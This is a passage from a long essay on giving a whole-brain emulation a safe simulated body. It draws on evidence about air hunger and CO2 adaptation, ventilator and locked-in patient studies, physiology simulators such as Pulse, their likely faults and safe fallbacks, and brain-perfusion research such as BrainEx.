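The effect could be large. Suppose a patient with a carbon dioxide level of 27 mmHg has a normal blood pH of 7.40. By the equation given earlier, the patient's bicarbonate must be about 16 millimoles per litre. If carbon dioxide rises to 41 mmHg before the kidneys respond, the pH falls to 7.22. A person with the usual 24 millimoles per litre would need a carbon dioxide level of 61 mmHg to become that acidic. The patient's pH returns to 7.40 once bicarbonate has risen to about 24.5.

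In the experiment, the patients' air hunger fully adapted but their arterial pH did not fully return to its original value, so the kidneys seem to explain only part of the change. Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues suggest that the chemoreceptors and the pathways that produce air hunger also adapted. This is plausible, but they measured acidity in the blood, not in the fluid around the brainstem, which has its own bicarbonate level.

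Healthy people seem to adapt less. Ten volunteers spent five days with carbon dioxide held 8 mmHg above normal. Their ventilation did not adapt substantially, and their breathing response to extra carbon dioxide did not weaken, even though their blood chemistry partly compensated. If the ventilated patients' drive to breathe also stayed high, their air hunger must have faded between the brainstem's command to breathe and the feeling. Alternatively, years on a ventilator may have made their drive more adaptable.

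The two explanations have different consequences for an emulation:

- **If the kidneys are responsible**, there is no reason to wait. The makers could set the bicarbonate value to match the carbon dioxide value before the emulation wakes.
- **If nerve cells are responsible**, the emulation can adapt only if its model includes the slow processes that change how strongly those cells respond. A model with accurate fast signalling but fixed connection strengths might stay as uncomfortable as it was on the first day.

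### Why a normal level can feel like too little

Adaptation can also make a normal carbon dioxide level uncomfortable. Many long-term ventilator users prefer large breaths, which remove more carbon dioxide. Patel, Chong and Baydur (2022), in *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology*, describe a typical case in which the arterial level of a patient with muscular dystrophy has gradually fallen to between 20 and 30 mmHg. If doctors try to raise it by making each breath even 30 to 50 millilitres smaller, the patient becomes uncomfortable and wants the old settings back.

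This evidence is partly personal observation, and such patients presumably know that someone has changed the ventilator. But their discomfort is about what the earlier worked example would predict if the threshold for air hunger had fallen with the patient's resting carbon dioxide. Losing 50 millilitres of inflation should by itself add only 3.5 points on the 100-point scale. If the original breaths were 800 millilitres, of which 150 never reached the alveoli, the same cut would also raise carbon dioxide from 25 to about 27 mmHg, adding another 22 points for someone already at the threshold.

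Patel and colleagues also suggest that the threshold has reset. One possible chemical reason is that the body excretes bicarbonate when carbon dioxide is low, so a small rise in carbon dioxide then has more effect on acidity.

Large breaths are also preferable because inflating the lungs relieves air hunger. *Respiratory Management Following Spinal Cord Injury*, a clinical guideline, recommends starting people with tetraplegia on breaths of 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, or about 1 litre for a 70-kilogram person. It warns that controlling carbon dioxide with smaller or slower breaths can cause distress. Doctors can instead raise carbon dioxide while keeping breaths large by adding dead space, a length of tubing from which the patient rebreathes some exhaled gas. The guideline also cites a report that ventilated patients often ask for larger breaths because they feel breathless,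 even when their blood gases are normal.

An emulation could develop the same preference. If its makers chose a low carbon dioxide value for safety and kept it there for weeks, the brain might adapt, and a normal value might then feel suffocating. The makers would need to raise the value slowly while keeping the simulated breaths large. If the person they scanned had lived on a ventilator, textbook carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values could cause air hunger from the start.

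### A month without relief

*Locked-in Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Kumta, Carter and colleagues, 2022) describes a 48-year-old man with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. He was conscious but completely paralysed, and could not communicate for 31 days. After he recovered, he said he had been breathless "most of the time", and that it was "like being buried at the beach with only a straw protruding for breathing".

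The ventilator gave him breaths averaging 7 millilitres per kilogram, and staff often adjusted it to keep his carbon dioxide normal. He worked out from their conversations that he was comfortable with breaths of 800 to 850 millilitres, or about 9 millilitres per kilogram. One nurse routinely increased the breathing rate when he showed signs of stress, and his breathlessness usually stopped within two breaths. He had been breathless despite taking two opioids, methadone and oxycodone, for pain.

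His month of paralysis was far longer than the one to three days in which Bloch-Salisbury's patients adapted. He may not have adapted because his settings kept changing as different teams took over, so his brain never had a steady level to adapt to. Another possible reason is that his breaths were too small, and people may adapt to extra carbon dioxide more easily than to too little inflation. Kumta and colleagues favour larger breaths for conscious patients. They note that a 1947 paralysed volunteer study also reported severe breathlessness and an overwhelming desire for a deep breath, while some later studies that used breaths of 12 to 15 millilitres per kilogram did not cause such severe distress.

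The disease may also have damaged his vagus nerve, since it had disturbed the automatic control of his heart rate and blood pressure. If so, he would be one of the closest human parallels to an emulation with weak lung signals, but nobody tested this. He also described quick relief, whereas air hunger in the laboratory usually takes several breaths to ease, so some of his relief may have come from knowing that the nurse had noticed.

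This case shows that a conscious person can remain very short of breath for weeks with normal carbon dioxide and a working ventilator, which is reason enough not to assume that an emulation will adapt. It cannot show how often adaptation fails, because it is one man's memory of an illness that also involved severe pain and disorientation.

### Breathlessness in lung disease and intensive care

People with chronic lung disease often stay breathless for years, as many participants in the opioid trials had, even though their bodies adapt in some ways. In the 1950s, Alexander, West and colleagues reported that people with emphysema and resulting heart disease tended to breathe less than normal, although low oxygen and acidic blood should have made them breathe more. Some also responded less than usual to carbon dioxide, but this weaker response evidently does not guarantee comfort.

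Lung disease is an imperfect test of adaptation because it tends to get worse, which keeps giving the brain something new to adapt to. Some of the breathlessness is also a sense of effort rather than air hunger. Since most patients in the BEAMS trial were comfortable at rest, the brain may adapt better to a constant problem than to one that changes with activity. An emulation might get used to a small, steady error in carbon dioxide more easily than to a lung program that failed whenever the emulation became active.

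Breathlessness is also common among people on ventilators in intensive care. About 40 percent report it, rating it 45 out of 100 on average. Janssen, Endeman and colleagues (2026), in *Dyspnea is related to clinical outcomes in patients weaning*, followed 156 people in 13 Dutch hospitals who were gradually coming off a ventilator and breathed through a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe. Of the 151 who could communicate, 58 percent were breathless on at least one day. When they reported breathlessness, they typically rated it 6 out of 10. It was more common at the end of a session without the ventilator, but patients also reported it in 15 percent of assessments made while the ventilator was running.

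The study also measured symptoms of post-traumatic stress 90 days after intensive care. Each extra day of breathlessness off the ventilator was associated with a score about 2.4 points higher, on a scale where 22 points indicated probable post-traumatic stress disorder. About a third of those who answered reached that score. The study cannot show that breathlessness caused the symptoms, because only 54 of the 109 survivors answered and sicker patients may have had both more breathlessness and more trauma.

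The man with Guillain-Barré syndrome had similar problems. When doctors interviewed him six weeks after he left hospital, he was still having flashbacks with panic-like reactions. Even if an emulation's air hunger faded after a few days, the memory of it might not. Restoring a copy saved before the distress would remove the memory, but the emulation would still have suffered.

### How content are people who live with extreme paralysis?

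Surveys of people with locked-in syndrome seem to support a more hopeful view. These people are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only with their eyes. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked members of a French patient association to rate their lives from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before their illness). Respondents in the final sample had been locked in for a median of eight years.

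*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports a six-year follow-up that used the same scale and the same association. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 people in Poland who were locked in by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Seventeen used a ventilator through a tracheostomy, and two used one with a mask.

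| Survey | People contacted | People who rated their lives | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 | 65 | 47 at zero or above, 18 below zero |
| Rousseau and colleagues, first survey | 197 | 46 | Median of +1.5 |
| Rousseau and colleagues, six years later | 67 | 39 | Median of +3 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 103 | 19 | 11 above zero, 8 below zero |

All 17 people who used a ventilator through a tracheostomy said they would choose it again. Healthy people tend to expect much worse. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 36 percent of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and 39 percent were unsure.

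#### Do carers underestimate them?

Carers often misjudge patients' wellbeing, though the size of the error is uncertain. *Understanding Quality of Life for People with Motor Neurone Disease* reviewed 23 papers on tracheostomy ventilation and found that users tended to rate their lives better than relatives or professionals had expected. In the Polish study, carers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were. They also rated the patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, but this difference was not statistically significant. An emulation's makers should therefore give its own account more weight than their guesses, whether gloomy or hopeful.

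#### Who is missing?

Non-response is a serious problem in all three studies. In Bruno's survey of people with locked-in syndrome, the happy group was 47 people, only 28 percent of those invited. Another 11 percent were unhappy, and the rest did not reply or gave incomplete answers. The survey is often summarised as showing that 72 percent of people with the syndrome are happy, but that figure covers only those who gave complete answers. The people who skipped the quality-of-life questions had more pain than those who answered them, so the missing ratings were probably lower on average.

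The French surveys also drew respondents from the same association within about a year of each other. Many of the same people may have answered both, so the surveys may not be independent evidence.

People who die early cannot take part either. Rousseau and colleagues cite 87 percent mortality in the first four months when a blocked or burst blood vessel causes the syndrome. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier. This might reflect adaptation, or it might mean that unhappy people die sooner, as Bruno and colleagues acknowledge.

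Following the same people over time is a better test. Rousseau's group had well-being ratings from both points in time for only 30 people, of whom 11 improved, 10 stayed the same and 9 got worse. This suggests that well-being is fairly stable after the first few years, but it cannot show what happened in the first weeks, when an emulation would be most at risk.

The Polish sample avoids part of this problem. Patients in Poland have no legal way to stop invasive ventilation, so people who regretted it could not have left the sample by stopping it. Twelve of the 17 had also started it in an emergency, and their well-being was no different from that of people who had planned it. However, only 19 people took part, and they all lived with a carer.

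#### Have their standards changed?

A person's idea of a good life can change after a serious illness, which researchers call response shift. Someone might give a rating of +3 because they now care more about their family than about walking. That can be a real improvement, but it does not mean that an unpleasant sensation has weakened. An emulation might likewise come to value its life while still feeling short of air, so a rising overall rating would not show that its air hunger had faded.

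The surveys tie the scale to people's own memories to limit this effect, but the ratings are still hard to interpret. In Bruno's survey, only about half of the happy group wanted to be resuscitated if their heart stopped.

#### Were they short of air?

Most of these people probably had enough ventilation. Only about a third of Rousseau's group had a tracheostomy, and the main reason for it was trouble swallowing. The Polish patients did depend on ventilators, but their carers could adjust the machines. ALS mainly affects the nerves that control movement, so when the ventilator filled their lungs, the vagus nerves could probably still carry that signal to the brain.

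Studies of other ventilator users have the same limitation. *Long-term outcome and health-related quality of life in difficult-to-wean patients* found that people who still needed a ventilator had emotional and social scores similar to those of people who had come off one. The researchers measured these scores about four to five years after intensive care, when those still using a ventilator were presumably receiving settings they could tolerate.

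These studies are good evidence that people can adapt to paralysis and to dependence on a machine, but almost none that they can adapt to air hunger, because few of those surveyed are likely to have had it constantly. The man with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who had the same kind of paralysis but got too little air, called the experience "a living nightmare".

### What can wait and what cannot

An emulation's makers could usually pause it and correct a value before it felt anything more. Accepting early distress would make sense only if they could not correct its cause, and even then they could leave the emulation paused.

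Several things should therefore be right from the first moment:

- Carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values that match each other and the original person.
- Lung signals that represent large, regular breaths. No experiment has shown that people adapt to losing these signals while their drive to breathe is high.
- Leptin, glucose and arterial pressure signals. Children born without working leptin can remain intensely hungry for years, so the brain does not necessarily learn to ignore a missing signal.
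- A way for the emulation to report discomfort and get immediate relief. Without one, it could be in the position of a locked-in patient whose nurses do not notice.

The makers could leave the brain to adapt to other changes. People seem able to get used to a ventilator that sets their breathing rhythm, and most people tolerate the loss of vagal signals from the gut. Many also come to terms with being unable to move, though this may take months or years and probably depends on having company and being able to communicate. These changes might still be upsetting, so the makers should explain them to the person before the scan.

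Small changes in carbon dioxide fall between these groups. Bloch-Salisbury's patients adapted to a rise of roughly 5 to 14 mmHg a day. Only four people took part, so a more cautious pace would be 1 or 2 mmHg for each day the emulation experiences, with the simulated breaths kept large. The makers should ask the emulation about its breathing after each step. If it reports air hunger, they should return to the previous value at once, because continued discomfort could mean the model lacks the slow processes needed to adapt.

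## Building a virtual body from physiology simulators

The makers of an emulation need a program that generates its body signals. Medical researchers have spent decades building simulators that model the heart, lungs, kidneys and blood together, mainly to study disease, train doctors and test medical devices. These simulators could provide much of a virtual body. However, they mostly output pressures, volumes and gas levels, whereas a brain receives nerve impulses and hormones.

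### From Guyton's circulation model to Pulse

Most of these models descend from one that Arthur Guyton and colleagues published in 1972, according to *Thoroughly Calibrated Modular Agent-Based Model of the Human Cardiovascular and Renal Systems*. Guyton's model represented the circulation as linked control loops and became the basis for understanding how long-term blood pressure depends on sodium and water. The same paper says the model is hard to use in research because it is complex, lacks a complete description and contains some misconceptions.

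HumMod, a later model in this tradition, has about 8,000 variables and was developed over 40 years. *Validation of an integrative mathematical model of dehydration and rehydration* describes it as mainly a model of the circulation, with supporting models of hormones, metabolism and breathing. HumMod covers 14 organ systems and represents a healthy 37-year-old man, according to *The Creation of Surrogate Models for Fast Estimation of Complex Model Outcomes*. It includes some hormones that an emulation would need, such as angiotensin II, but *In silico trial of baroreflex activation therapy* notes that some of the model's hormone and nerve responses come from animal experiments.

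The Pulse Physiology Engine is newer and easier to connect to other software. It began as a modified copy of BioGears, a simulator funded by the US Department of Defense. The software company Kitware now maintains it with a team that includes BioGears' original core developers. Kitware's *About Pulse* explains that the program represents each major body system as an electrical circuit. Pressure corresponds to voltage, flow to current, a narrow airway to a resistor and a stretchy lung to a capacitor. Pulse recalculates the whole body every 20 milliseconds and can run in real time.

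Pulse is free, open-source and still under development. Version 4.3.1 appeared in January 2025, and Kitware has since announced version 4.4.0. A broader project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the Whole Person Physiome, aims to combine the interactions of all the major organs in one framework. The Center for Reproducible Biomedical Modeling's *Whole Person Physiome 1st Data Jamboree* invited researchers to explore the project's initial release in August 2026.

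### How accurate are they?

Kitware compares 479 of Pulse's outputs with published measurements or expert judgement. For the standard male patient, agreement is good for 393 outputs, fair for 58 and poor for 28. For the standard female patient, the figures are 378, 48 and 53. Only one output concerns hormones and only one concerns the gut, so this validation covers little of what an emulation would need from either system.

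A "good" rating generally means within 10 percent of the expected value, which is adequate for training a doctor but may not be for an emulation. A 10 percent error in a carbon dioxide level of 40 mmHg is 4 mmHg, which could add 44 points of air hunger at the slope of 11 points per mmHg used earlier. Blood concentration has even less room for error, since an increase of 2 to 3 percent can cause thirst. Many of Pulse's errors are probably much smaller than 10 percent, but a "good" rating does not guarantee that.

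How much validation a model needs also depends on its purpose. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) assessed a model meant for testing software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support. Their method rates risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. They rated the model's risk as medium-low because other tests would also inform the decision and no patient would be connected to the model. They judged it suitable for that use but noted that evidence from living patients was limited and that more diverse data were needed.

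The simulator would be an emulation's only source of blood gases, and an error could make the emulation suffer. Hennigs and colleagues also cite a review that found that only a minority of studies of ventilation models met comprehensive validation standards. The makers should therefore treat an existing simulator as a starting point and adjust it to measurements from the person they scan.

### Turning body variables into nerve signals

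A simulator might calculate that the lungs contain 2.8 litres of air, but the vagus nerve signals lung stretch through impulses in many fibres, each with its own threshold and firing rate. The makers of a virtual body would have to calculate the impulses in each fibre.

The makers first need a response curve for each type of sensor. For example, models of the circulation commonly use an S-shaped curve to convert arterial pressure into a baroreceptor firing rate, and some also make the rate depend on how fast the pressure is changing. The makers then need to spread the signal over fibres with different thresholds and choose the timing of individual impulses. If the program changed every fibre's rate at the same moment, 50 times a second, it might impose an artificial rhythm on the brainstem. Smoothing the values between steps and giving each fibre its own irregular timing would reduce this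 risk.

Three models that join simulated neurons to a simulated body have already had to simplify this conversion:

- Molkov, Shevtsova and colleagues (2014), in *A Closed-Loop Model of the Respiratory System*, connected a rat's brainstem circuits to its lungs. The stretch signal is simply the volume of air above the resting level, so it is zero between breaths. Real lungs keep some stretch receptors active even then.
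- Diekman, Thomas and Wilson (2017), in *Eupnea, tachypnea, and autoresuscitation in a closed-loop respiratory control model*, used one simulated brainstem neuron, lungs and blood oxygen. An S-shaped curve converts the oxygen level into input to the neuron. The model has no carbon dioxide.
- Iwamoto, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2024), in *In–silico simultaneous respiratory and circulatory measurement during voluntary breathing*, combined human breathing and circulation with simplified brain circuits. Most of its outputs were close to measurements from young men during leg exercise, but diastolic blood pressure was 10 to 20 mmHg too high.

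None of these models could serve as an emulation's body without changes. In Molkov's, for example, the blood returning to the lungs always has a carbon dioxide level of 45 mmHg. This works for ordinary breathing, but if breathing stopped, the arterial level would settle near 45 mmHg instead of continuing to rise.

Iwamoto's model represents mental stress as an input to the amygdala. This input raises heart rate and blood pressure but does not change breathing, so the model would be a poor one for studying panic.

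Hormones are simpler in one respect, because a simulator can output their concentrations directly, but the makers would still have to deliver them to the right receptors in the right units. Pulse also outputs plasma concentration, which could supply the thirst sensors if the makers calibrated it closely enough.

### Removing the built-in controllers

Physiology simulators already contain a simplified brainstem. Pulse decides how much to breathe with this formula from Kitware's *Respiratory Methodology*:

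alveolar ventilation = (30.24 × e^(−0.05 × oxygen) + 1.44) × (carbon dioxide − 35.5)

Ventilation is in litres per minute, and the gas levels are arterial pressures in mmHg. The first term represents the peripheral chemoreceptors and the second represents the central ones. The result is zero when carbon dioxide is at or below 35.5 mmHg.

With oxygen at 100 mmHg and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, the formula gives 7.4 litres a minute. An adult producing 250 millilitres of carbon dioxide a minute needs only 5.4 litres, so carbon dioxide would fall until the formula's output matched the amount needed, at about 39 mmHg. Pulse then sets a breath size and rate, and generates the muscle pressure that expands the chest. It also weakens this pressure when a ventilator inflates the lungs, which roughly imitates the Hering–Breuer reflex.

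An emulated brainstem controls breathing and circulation itself, so the makers would have to remove Pulse's chemoreceptor formula, breath timer and stretch reflex, and let the emulation's phrenic commands set the muscle pressure. They would also have to replace Pulse's automatic control of the heart and blood vessels with the emulation's vagal and sympathetic commands. They could keep the simulated muscles, lungs, heart and blood.

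Pulse lets users hold chosen parameters at fixed values and connect outside programs to its circuits, according to Kitware's *Version 4.3.0*. The same release notes mention a "dyspnea" setting, but it only reduces the rate or size of simulated breaths, and Pulse has no measure of how breathing feels.

### One breath through the loop

Pulse's standard patient weighs 77 kilograms, has about 2.3 litres of air in the lungs after breathing out and takes in 0.54 litres with each breath. If an emulation breathes 12 times a minute, Pulse's timing formula makes each inhalation last about 1.6 seconds.

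1. **At 0 seconds**, the emulated brainstem sends a command to the phrenic nerve. The connecting program measures the firing over 20 milliseconds and converts it into muscle pressure.
2. **From 0 to 1.6 seconds**, the simulated diaphragm contracts. If each unit of pressure (1 cmH₂O) expands the lungs by 0.1 litres, the command has to generate 5.4 units for a normal breath. Lung volume rises to about 2.85 litres.
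3. **During the same 1.6 seconds**, the stretch fibres fire faster as the lungs fill. Their signals reach the brainstem one or two time steps after each change in volume. They should relieve air hunger, although in an awake adult a breath of this size probably has little effect on the timing of the next one.
4. **From 1.6 to 5 seconds**, the command stops and the lungs recoil. The stretch fibres return to their resting rate.
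5. **Several seconds after the breath began**, blood that has exchanged gases with the fresh air reaches the carotid bodies. Their firing falls slightly and affects a later breath. The central chemoreceptors respond over minutes.

The loop needs two delays because the stretch signal must arrive during the breath that caused it, while the blood gas signal normally arrives during a later breath.

### If the lungs stop for a minute

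Now suppose the lung module fails just after a breath out. The brain, heart and metabolism keep running, and carbon dioxide builds up.

When doctors clamped the breathing tubes of 14 anaesthetised adults, arterial carbon dioxide rose by about 12 mmHg in the first minute and 3.4 mmHg in each later minute. The early rise is faster because the blood returning to the lungs already contains more carbon dioxide than arterial blood. This curve roughly fits those figures, with t in seconds and an assumed time constant of 15 seconds for the early rise:

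carbon dioxide = 40 + 8.6 × (1 − e^(−t ÷ 15)) + 3.4 × t ÷ 60

We can estimate air hunger by putting these values into the earlier steady-state formula with a tidal volume of zero. Air hunger lags behind its causes, so in the table we also assume that the rating moves towards the formula's result with a time constant of 30 seconds. The emulation starts with no air hunger, and the table gives one rating for each of the two thresholds in the earlier example.

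| Time without breaths | Carbon dioxide | Rating with a 43 mmHg threshold | Rating with a 36.5 mmHg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 45 mmHg | 14% | 28% |
| 20 seconds | 47 mmHg | 35% | 49% |
| 30 seconds | 49 mmHg | 54% | 63% |
| 40 seconds | 50 mmHg | 67% | 74% |
| 60 seconds | 52 mmHg | 83% | 86% |

The choice of threshold hardly matters after a minute, because both versions are close to the top of the scale. The estimate is rough but broadly consistent with the experiment by Gandevia and colleagues, in which paralysed volunteers lasted an average of 78 seconds after the ventilator stopped. An awake person produces carbon dioxide faster than an anaesthetised one, so the real rise could be somewhat quicker.

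Falling oxygen would raise the demand for ventilation further. By Pulse's formula, demand after a minute would be 27 litres a minute if oxygen stayed at 100 mmHg, but 65 litres a minute if it fell to 50 mmHg. The makers could avoid this extra drive by holding the oxygen signal at its normal value.

If the entire body program froze instead, carbon dioxide would stay at 40 mmHg and the stretch signal would stick at its last value. If this happened at the end of a breath out, the emulation would have a normal drive to breathe but get no new breaths. If it happened with the lungs full, the breathing commands might pause, as they did in Molkov's model when steadily increasing inflation stopped inhalation.

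### Other faults and their signs

The simulator can also keep running but send the wrong signals. The effects below are mostly inferences from how the loop works.

| Fault | Likely effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse's breathing controller is still on | The chest breathes whatever the emulation commands | Breaths continue when the makers block the phrenic commands |
| Both controllers drive the chest | Too much ventilation | Low carbon dioxide and weak phrenic commands |
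| The stretch signal is late | Each inhalation lasts too long, and the next one may start late | A slow rhythm that speeds up when the delay is shortened |
| The blood gas signal is late | The emulation repeatedly overcorrects | Breathing commands that grow and fade |
| The stretch signal is missing | Long, strong inhalations, with less relief | Phrenic commands that do not change when lung volume does |
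| Oxygen is in the wrong units | A false signal of severe oxygen shortage | Strong commands despite normal simulated blood gases |
| Carbon dioxide is in the wrong units | The drive may disappear or become extreme | Commands that do not fit the simulated carbon dioxide level |

In Molkov's model, the researchers gradually increased the carbon dioxide in the simulated air. The rat began to use its abdominal muscles to breathe out at a concentration of 2.6 percent with the stretch signal intact, but at 1.2 percent without it. An emulation that commands its abdominal muscles at rest might therefore have a fault in its lung signals, not only too much carbon dioxide.

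#### Wrong units

Many countries measure blood gases in kilopascals instead of mmHg. A normal oxygen level of 100 mmHg is 13.3 kilopascals. In Diekman's model, 100 mmHg produces an input of about 0.16 nanosiemens to the breathing neuron. If the program received 13.3 and treated it as mmHg, the input would be 0.595 nanosiemens, almost the maximum of 0.6. The emulation's carotid signals would then indicate an extreme oxygen shortage even though the oxygen level in its simulated blood was normal.

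The same mistake with carbon dioxide would turn 40 mmHg into 5.3 mmHg and remove most of the drive to breathe. The reverse mistake would be worse, because a program that uses kilopascals would treat 40 as 300 mmHg. Checking the units before connecting the brain would prevent these errors.

#### Mismatched clocks

Pulse advances only when another program triggers it, as Kitware explains, so its clock can easily drift from the brain's. Suppose the brain runs ten times faster than the body, and the body supplies breaths at a fixed rate of 13 a minute. A breath would come every 4.6 seconds of body time, but the emulation would experience 46 seconds between breaths. It could become severely short of air even though the body program showed a normal breathing rate.

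If the emulation controlled the breaths itself, its commands would reach the slow body as rapid, brief pulses, and the simulated lungs might have too little time to fill. In either case, the makers could detect the problem by counting the breaths in one minute on each clock. Unequal counts would mean the clocks were out of sync.

#### A fault that outlasts its cause

Diekman's model has two stable breathing states. In one, the neuron fires in bursts and the lungs fill about ten times a minute. In the other, the neuron fires rapidly and continuously, but the muscles cannot keep up, so little air moves and oxygen stays critically low. The model recovers by itself from brief interruptions of the oxygen signal, but a long one can push it from the first state into the second.

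This is one neuron with no carbon dioxide response, so an emulated brainstem might not behave the same way. But if it did, the emulation would probably feel severe air hunger, and restoring the missing signal might not end it. The makers would have to return both brain and body to a saved state from before the interruption.

In the model, an isolated neuron can produce about ten bursts a minute, much like the connected one, but by a different mechanism. A normal rhythm in a brainstem tested on its own would therefore be weak evidence that breathing will stay stable after the brainstem is connected.

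### A safe fallback

If the virtual body fails, the safest response is to pause the brain. A paused brain presumably feels nothing, because nothing in it changes, so the pause could last as long as the repair takes.

The simplest way to do this is to make the brain wait for the body. The brain would run for 20 milliseconds of simulated time, send its commands and stop. The body would then calculate its next 20 milliseconds and return the new signals, and the brain would not start again until they arrived. This would also prevent the clocks from drifting apart and stop the brain from reading values while Pulse was still changing them, which Kitware warns users to avoid. The drawback is that the emulation could run only as fast as the slower program.

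Linssen and Koene point out that a simulation's state is usually well defined only before and after each time step. The makers should therefore freeze the brain between steps. They should save the body's state at the same moment, because a brain that expects full lungs could otherwise resume with empty lungs.

The body program could keep returning the same values, and these could all look normal, with carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg and no alarm. Checking only that the program still replies would not detect this. The makers could detect it by checking that Pulse's simulated time had advanced and that the lung volume had changed over the last few seconds.

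Holding the last good values is a weaker option, but it could help if parts of the brain ran on different computers and could not all stop at once. It is better than sending zeros, but the last values may already include the fault. For example, after 20 seconds without breaths, the program would hold carbon dioxide at 47 mmHg. A stored recording of comfortable breaths with a slightly low carbon dioxide value would be safer. In the example above, the rating was only about 5 to 15 percent after five seconds, so the makers should aim to switch within five seconds of the emulation's experienced time.

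Pulse begins each simulation by settling into a stable resting state. The makers should let this finish, then check the blood gases and lung signals before starting the brain.

### Do simulated worms and flies have internal organs?

Embodied animal models already connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the roundworm *C. elegans* combine neurons, body mechanics and surroundings, and reproduce basic behaviours. A zebrafish model turns to follow moving scenery, as real larvae do. Models of the entire fruit fly brain predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

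These bodies are built to move and to sense the outside world. The September 2025 overview mentions no simulated heart, gut or blood chemistry in any of them. A fly model can activate the feeding circuit without digesting anything, so nothing would signal that the fly was full. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling through which many hormones and internal states affect the brain.

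Adding organs to these models would be useful practice, but it would not test air hunger. Worms have no lungs, and flies breathe through a network of air tubes. A rat or mouse would be a better test because its diaphragm, stretch receptors and brainstem are much like a person's. Molkov's rat model is closer to such a test than any embodied worm or fly, even though it has no forebrain and represents each group of neurons as a single unit.

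### A full simulator or a few signals?

A full simulator could make an emulation's body respond as a person's does. If the emulation went for a run in its virtual surroundings, its heart would beat faster, its muscles would produce more carbon dioxide and it would breathe harder. The makers could also set the body's lung size, metabolic rate and resting breathing rate to match the original person.

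The drawback is that a simulator this large can fail in many ways. HumMod's 8,000 variables affect one another, so a fault in the kidneys might eventually change blood pressure, thirst and breathing. The kidneys are also one of Pulse's weakest parts. Of the 36 outputs for substances in the kidneys, 10 agree poorly with reference values for the standard male patient and 19 for the standard female patient. An emulation doesn't need to filter its blood, so there is little reason to accept these errors.

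Fixed signals, such as the constant values suggested earlier and a repeating pattern of lung inflation, would be much easier for the makers to check. But a fixed carbon dioxide value could not correct for oversensitive chemoreceptors, and the signals would not respond when the emulation exerted itself.

A small mixed system seems best for a first emulation. It would add a simulated diaphragm to the simulated lung and carbon dioxide ceiling suggested earlier, and hold the other signals at measured values. The makers could test every variable before connecting the brain. They could also run Pulse alongside this system, without connecting Pulse to the emulation, and investigate whenever their outputs differed. If the emulation later wanted a body that could exercise, the makers could add a simulated heart with its pressure sensors and leave out the kidneys.

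## Checking for distress and preventing awareness

Even if the makers of an emulation set every signal carefully, they could not be sure the emulation was comfortable, especially before it could answer questions. In the nearest real case, researchers who keep a brain working outside a body guard against suffering mainly by keeping the brain electrically silent. An emulation's makers could begin the same way, but they would eventually want it to wake up, so they should find as many faults as possible before then.

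### Pig brains four hours after death

In 1964, the neurosurgeon Robert White and colleagues reported keeping isolated monkey brains viable with a mechanical pump. In the early 1990s, other researchers kept whole guinea pig brains working by pumping fluid through their blood vessels (perfusion). The researchers recorded signals in the circuit that links smell to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. These brains were cold and had spent little or no time without circulation, according to Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem*.

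Vrselja and colleagues attempted a harder experiment with a system called BrainEx. ScienceAlert reports that they obtained 32 pig brains from a food processing facility, connected them to the system four hours after death and perfused them for six hours at body temperature. The pump imitated a pulse, and the fluid carried oxygen on haemoglobin but contained no blood cells.

Fewer cells died than in the comparison brains. Blood vessels and glia, the brain's support cells, responded to stimuli again. The brains used oxygen at about the normal rate but more glucose than usual. The researchers found working neurons in slices cut from the hippocampus, but recordings from the surface of the whole brains stayed flat. Medical News Today quotes Vrselja as saying the team never saw the organised electrical activity associated with awareness.

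The team had taken several precautions against it:

- The fluid contained drugs that block neurons from firing.
- The researchers monitored the brain's overall electrical activity throughout.
- They kept general anaesthetics ready, and could also cool the brain if organised activity appeared.
- They agreed in advance not to continue experiments with revived activity without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

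Vrselja and colleagues say they were not trying to maintain awareness. They think any experiment that deliberately keeps a brain electrically active without measures to suppress that activity needs more extensive ethical review, because the brain might suffer. An emulation's makers would be planning this kind of experiment.

BrainEx provides almost no evidence about air hunger. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* explains that the surgeons isolated the brain above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The medulla contains the circuits that generate the breathing rhythm, so the pig brains probably had no drive to breathe. A whole-brain emulation would have that drive as soon as it started running.

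### Human brains under propofol

Vrselja now runs Bexorg, a company that uses BrainEx to test drugs on donated human brains. It processed more than 700 brains in the five years to May 2026, according to Bleeding Edge Biology's *Brain Perfusion Drug Testing*. Each brain stays on the machine for up to 24 hours, and the company hopes to extend this to two weeks.

Bexorg suppresses the brains' electrical activity with propofol, a common general anaesthetic. The company says spontaneous firing would use up energy and destroy the tissue, and argues that there can be no consciousness without organised activity. Brendan Parent, a bioethicist on Bexorg's outside advisory board, says the brains have almost no coordinated firing when they arrive, because of the recent death and the effects of age and disease.

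Suppression also has a practical drawback. The Debrief's *This Startup is Reviving Human Brains to Explore New Treatments* points out that researchers cannot tell from a silent brain whether a drug might cause seizures. Similarly, an emulation under simulated anaesthesia could pass every test and still have a fault that appeared only when it woke.

Bexorg says that donors or their families specifically authorise brain research. An emulation's makers could get better consent, because they could discuss the start-up plan and the stopping rules with the person before the scan.

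### What does a flat recording prove?

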